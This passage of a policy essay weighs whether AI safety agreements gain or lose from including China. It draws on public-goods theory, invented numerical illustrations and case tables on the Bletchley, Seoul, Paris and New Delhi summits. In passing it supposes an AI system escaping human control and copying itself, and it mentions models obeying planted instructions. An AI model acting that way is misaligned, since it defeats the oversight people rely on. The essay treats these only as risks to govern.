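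Past agreements offer some support for the idea that wide membership need not dilute an agreement unless all members must adopt the same policy. GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, soon included India, one of the most protectionist states in the world, and Gilligan found no sign that its founders worried about dilution. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did not require all members to reach the same level of emissions. Europe's monetary union needed a single policy because its members share one money supply, and governments there argued about starting with a "hard core" of members.

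One weakness of the model that matters for China is its assumption that no treaty can start until every invited state accepts. The fifth country signs only because of this assumption. It would be better off staying outside and benefiting from the others' cuts without committing to any itself. Gilligan admits that real treaties rarely work that way, and he does not claim to model negotiations in general.

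AI agreements fall on both sides of Gilligan's distinction between identical and separate commitments. All governments that sign a summit declaration sign the same text, so one reluctant government can weaken it for everyone. A promise to test models before release could differ from country to country. But the states in Gilligan's model only want less pollution from one another, whereas AI rivals also want to stay ahead and keep secrets. Letting each country make its own commitments would not make a joint test any safer.

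### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose ten like-minded states would each make a safety effort of 8 on an invented scale. A rival makes an effort of 1 outside any agreement and would accept 3 inside one.

| Arrangement | Effort by each of the ten | Rival's effort | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays outside | 8 | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| Rival joins under one common standard | 3 | 3 | 33 | 3 |
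| Rival joins with separate commitments | 8 | 3 | 83 | 3 |

Separate commitments give the best result for both total effort and lowest effort. The choice between a common standard and exclusion depends on which of the two matters more. Compared with exclusion, a common standard raises the lowest effort from 1 to 3 but reduces the total by 48. It would produce a higher total only if the rival accepted a standard of at least about 7.4, which is nearly what the ten would do anyway.

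The middle row assumes the ten do no more than the standard requires. If they all kept to 8, the standard would be a floor and the total would be 83 again. It is uncertain whether they would, since some Western companies already make a pause depend on what competitors do. The bottom row is optimistic for a similar reason, because the ten might resent doing nearly three times as much as the rival.

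### Which measure suits which AI risk

The economist Scott Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), distinguishes problems by whose effort counts. Reducing greenhouse gases depends on total effort, because a tonne cut anywhere helps equally. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, because the campaign fails if one country doesn't eliminate it. For some problems the best single effort is enough, as with the polio vaccines, which researchers in the United States developed and the whole world uses.

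Progress in much safety research depends on total effort or on the best single effort. Each published study of why test scores are unreliable adds a little, and one good technique for stopping models from obeying planted instructions could help every developer. For these problems, the first row of the illustration is nearly as good as the third. If China is left out, its contribution is lost, which may be valuable, but the other countries can still make progress.

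For the most severe risks, the effort of the least careful developer is a better measure of safety than total effort. If a developer released an open-weight model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, careful work by every other developer would not undo the release. The same applies to a system that escapes human control and copies itself. For these risks, a common standard that includes the rival could be worthwhile even if total effort fell substantially.

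But this holds only if the rival's higher effort is enough to prevent the release. Barrett calls disease eradication "binary" because it either happens or does not. If preventing a release like the one above took an effort of 5, a rival that moved from 1 to 3 would still allow it, and the ten would have lowered their own standards without any benefit.

Only countries whose companies can build such models can be the weakest participant. Adding China to an agreement therefore does much more to reduce this kind of risk than adding Switzerland or Kenya, which does little. Keeping the United States also matters a lot, because its companies can be the weak point too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A useful agreement on the most severe risks might need only a handful of members, as long as they included both China and the United States.

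Problems of mutual restraint complicate this. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, used Barrett's categories to discuss safe AI and gave nuclear non-proliferation as an example of "mutual restraint", where each state gains if the others hold back but is tempted not to do so itself. A pause in training the most powerful models would be similar, and would need some way to check compliance and punish cheats.

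Common definitions and test methods are easier. Pilots and air traffic controllers need a shared language, and such a standard becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. Gilligan's condition for a trade-off is met, because members must accept identical terms, but they may care little about the exact terms as long as everyone uses them. This is the strongest theoretical reason to include a Chinese institute in the Network's work on methods.

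The categories also overlap in practice. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper with Western and Chinese co-authors, that some safety work also advances AI capabilities. Governments may want to share the safety gain and withhold the capability, but often they cannot separate the two. In economists' terms, the Network's published guidance is a public good, open to anyone, while test results that members exchange privately are a "club good", which they can keep from outsiders. China is excluded from the Network, so it has access to the guidance but not to the private test results.

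### The cases side by side

| Case | How far China was let in | What participants agreed | Did anyone have to act differently? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Government signed | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Hardly | More summits, and a scientific report with a Chinese nominee |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Left out | Plans to test models and share results | A little, if governments carried out the plans | The Network |
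| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Attended but did not sign | Named severe risks and planned thresholds | Hardly | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024–25 | Three companies signed | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks are too high | Yes, but with no penalty | 12 companies published by December 2025, none of them Chinese |
| The Network, since 2024 | Government left out, some experts attended meetings | Work on shared testing methods | A little: members tested a model together | First best-practice guidance in July 2026 |
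| Paris statement, 2025 | Government signed | Access, openness and sustainability | No | A still milder text in New Delhi |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Government signed | Voluntary, industry-led measures | No | A summit in Geneva planned for 2027 |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | Government nominee and several scientists | A review of evidence, with no recommendations | No | Three editions, the last without American backing |
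| WAICO, 2026 | Founder and host | Training, standards and wider access to AI | Members pay contributions | No published standards so far |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | One of two parties | Warnings about AI incidents | Yes, once it works | No announcement by 4 December that it was working |

The cases broadly fit the idea that small groups do more. The two Bletchley texts are the best comparison, because the same host produced them within two days. The wide declaration set out principles, while the narrower testing statement planned joint work. But China was one of 18 parties missing from the testing statement, so the comparison doesn't show that China's absence in particular made it deeper.

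Even that depth may be overstated, because much of what members do at home would probably have happened without the Network. Britain and the United States, for example, were already building institutes to test models. The Network's pilot test probably did change what members do, since three institutes would otherwise have had little reason to study how to test the same model.

Downs and colleagues' argument about easy promises fits these cases better than their suggestion about membership. Governments and most Western companies kept the easy promises, to nominate experts and to publish safety frameworks. Several companies weakened the harder promise, to pause, and nobody punished them. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, distinguishes what members agree to on paper from what they do. The Seoul company commitments were the deepest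 in the table on paper but much shallower in practice.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the supposed dilemma "too simple" because depth has several dimensions. The Seoul ministers' statement supports their view. It was specific about dangers but required almost nothing, so whether it counts as deep depends on which dimension one measures.

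*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a theoretical study, contrasts narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that do not. Some AI safety cases show roughly the reverse of what one might expect from this. The US–China channel has only two members and is still not running. Its predecessor lapsed after a single meeting in 2024, while the large summits have carried on for three years. The summits may survive because they require so little that no government needs to leave.

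Ten cases cannot settle the matter, especially when the same few governments appear in most of them and the texts grew wider at the same time as governments lost interest in safety. Chatham House explains the general shallowness differently, arguing that rivalry between the United States and China, among other obstacles, makes proactive cooperation on AI unlikely whoever attends. It expects durable rules to come, if at all, in response to a crisis. The incident channel, announced two months after the Hugging Face break-in, may be a small example of this, although the two governments had agreed to talk about AI before the break-in.

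### Two awkward cases

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 even though it had left China out. This is a problem for the argument that excluding China would keep safety at the centre. A small group protects a demanding agenda only while its core members want one, and the founders' own priorities had most likely changed, since the British and American institutes had already renamed themselves.

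The new name is weak evidence that the Network's work became shallower, though. Seven months later its members completed their first guidance on testing, more than they had produced under the old name. The change is much stronger evidence against the claim that exclusion keeps safety on the agenda than against the claim that small groups get more done.

The Paris statement is harder to reconcile with the usual argument that China's reluctance weakens what other states can agree to. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain's refusal fits the argument quite well, because a committed government may see no point in signing a diluted text. The American refusal does not fit, since Vice-President Vance complained about too much regulation.

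If the illustration used the Paris summit instead, the United States could easily replace the rival as the reluctant state. The same is true of the International AI Safety Report, which the American government stopped backing while China kept a nominee on the panel. Neither Downs and colleagues nor Gilligan says that the reluctant state must be the geopolitical rival. Policymakers bring that assumption to the theory.

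Chinese companies' record on safety frameworks and risk assessment gives the assumption some support. China may well be the 3 in an agreement about company testing, but nobody has yet made it an offer that would test this.

### What each choice gained and cost

| | Effect | Evidence | Rival explanation or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from inclusion | Beijing acknowledged catastrophic risk in writing | Its signature at Bletchley | Chinese academics were already raising the danger, and signing cost little |
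| Gain from inclusion | Chinese experts joined a shared review of evidence | A Chinese nominee for all three editions of the scientific report | Britain might have found another way to involve them |
| Gain from inclusion | Safety practices spread to China | Chinese company commitments share wording with the Seoul ones | The Seoul text was public, and conduct changed little |
| Cost of inclusion | Weaker wording | Ministers in Seoul were more specific without China's signature | They had six more months, an interim scientific report and new company promises |
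| Cost of inclusion | Prestige for Beijing | Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley | Critics have not shown what the prestige let China do |
| Gain from exclusion | The Network could start, and the United States stayed in it | American membership survived the return of Donald Trump | The Network asks so little that Washington might have stayed anyway |
| Gain from exclusion | Less exposure of secrets | Britain and the United States tested an unreleased Claude model by themselves | They did this outside the Network, so its membership made no difference |
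| Cost of exclusion | No testing method that both sides accept | DeepSeek and CAISI gave very different accounts of the same model | The British and American institutes also reported opposite trends |
| Cost of exclusion | Little influence before a Chinese model comes out | Foreign institutes have mostly tested Chinese models after release | Chinese developers might have refused earlier access |
| Cost of exclusion | Separate Chinese forums | CnAISDA appeared within three months of the Network's first meeting, and WAICO followed | Xi had announced his own initiative before the Network existed, and chip controls explain WAICO better |

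The best-documented benefit of including China is the Chinese nominee, and the most plausible drawback is weaker wording. The claim that exclusion led to separate Chinese forums is popular but looks the weakest of the ten, at least for WAICO.

Counting rows would be misleading because some entries matter much more than others. The gains from inclusion are mostly statements and seats at meetings, which are visible but modest. The main benefit of exclusion is that sensitive information stays secret, and the main drawback is that foreign institutes have no established way to influence a dangerous Chinese model before its release. Both concern events that have not happened or that outsiders would not hear about. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, depending on whether they fear a leaked testing technique or an untested Chinese model more.

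Some of the risks and benefits also depend on the level of participation. A Chinese minister who signs a declaration sees no test questions, so the security objection does not apply to inviting him. But attending a summit does not help settle how DeepSeek's models should be scored.

### Designs that combine both

Britain used the simplest combination at Bletchley, with a wide declaration on the first day and a narrow session on testing on the second. In the illustration, this is a common floor of 3 for all 11 states plus a side agreement among the ten to keep doing 8, which gives the totals in the bottom row. But the actual declaration set a floor close to zero, and a wide text helps with the weakest participant only if it requires something of its signatories.

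Another option is to start small and widen later. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups struggle to agree on deep terms in a first trade agreement because their preferences differ, but expect the problem to fade in follow-up agreements. For AI, the founders would settle the method before inviting others to join. The Network has finished its first guidance and could widen now, though Beijing may not want to adopt rules it did not help write.

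Narrow working groups avoid some of that difficulty. The groups Adan and colleagues proposed could also keep a growing Network from settling for "the lowest common denominator", and the 2026 Singapore Consensus already works in a similar way. For projects that touch on models' abilities, Singer advised Britain to check each technical exchange for anything that might improve Chinese AI. He thought Britain had the expertise to do so.

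Separate commitments would suit the most severe risks better, and the Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. Industrial countries paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Together, these measures persuaded states with little interest in the ozone layer to join. The obvious equivalent for AI would be to offer China better access to chips in return for verified testing before release. But American policy is moving the other way, with tighter rules on chips since November 2026, and Washington would have to trust the tests. Still, without a similar reward or penalty, the rival in the illustration seems to have little reason to move from 1 to 3.

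The Kyoto Protocol on climate change is a cautionary example. It gave members different targets, as Gilligan recommends, but according to Barrett its negotiators still weakened it to win participants. The United States declined to ratify it anyway.

Governments can also build a wide arrangement out of two-party deals. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes inefficiencies in both approaches. A single agreement offers every state the same terms, however hard each finds it to comply, while separate deals fit each state better but require many negotiations. The US–China channel and Australia's planned AI dialogue with China could be the beginnings of such an arrangement. The two powers that build the leading models need few deals to cover most of the severe risk, so the amount of negotiation may be manageable.

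Scientists from China and the West made a more ambitious proposal in their 2024 Venice statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces in part. They asked for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and help states agree on how to prepare for emergencies. Such a body could have wide membership and a narrow task, the combination needed to address the weakest-participant problem.

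Such a body would still need precise duties. Barrett recalls that Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret. China was bound by the international rules on infectious disease, but these required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so it had no legal duty to report SARS. The US–China incident channel still has no list of incidents that must be reported.
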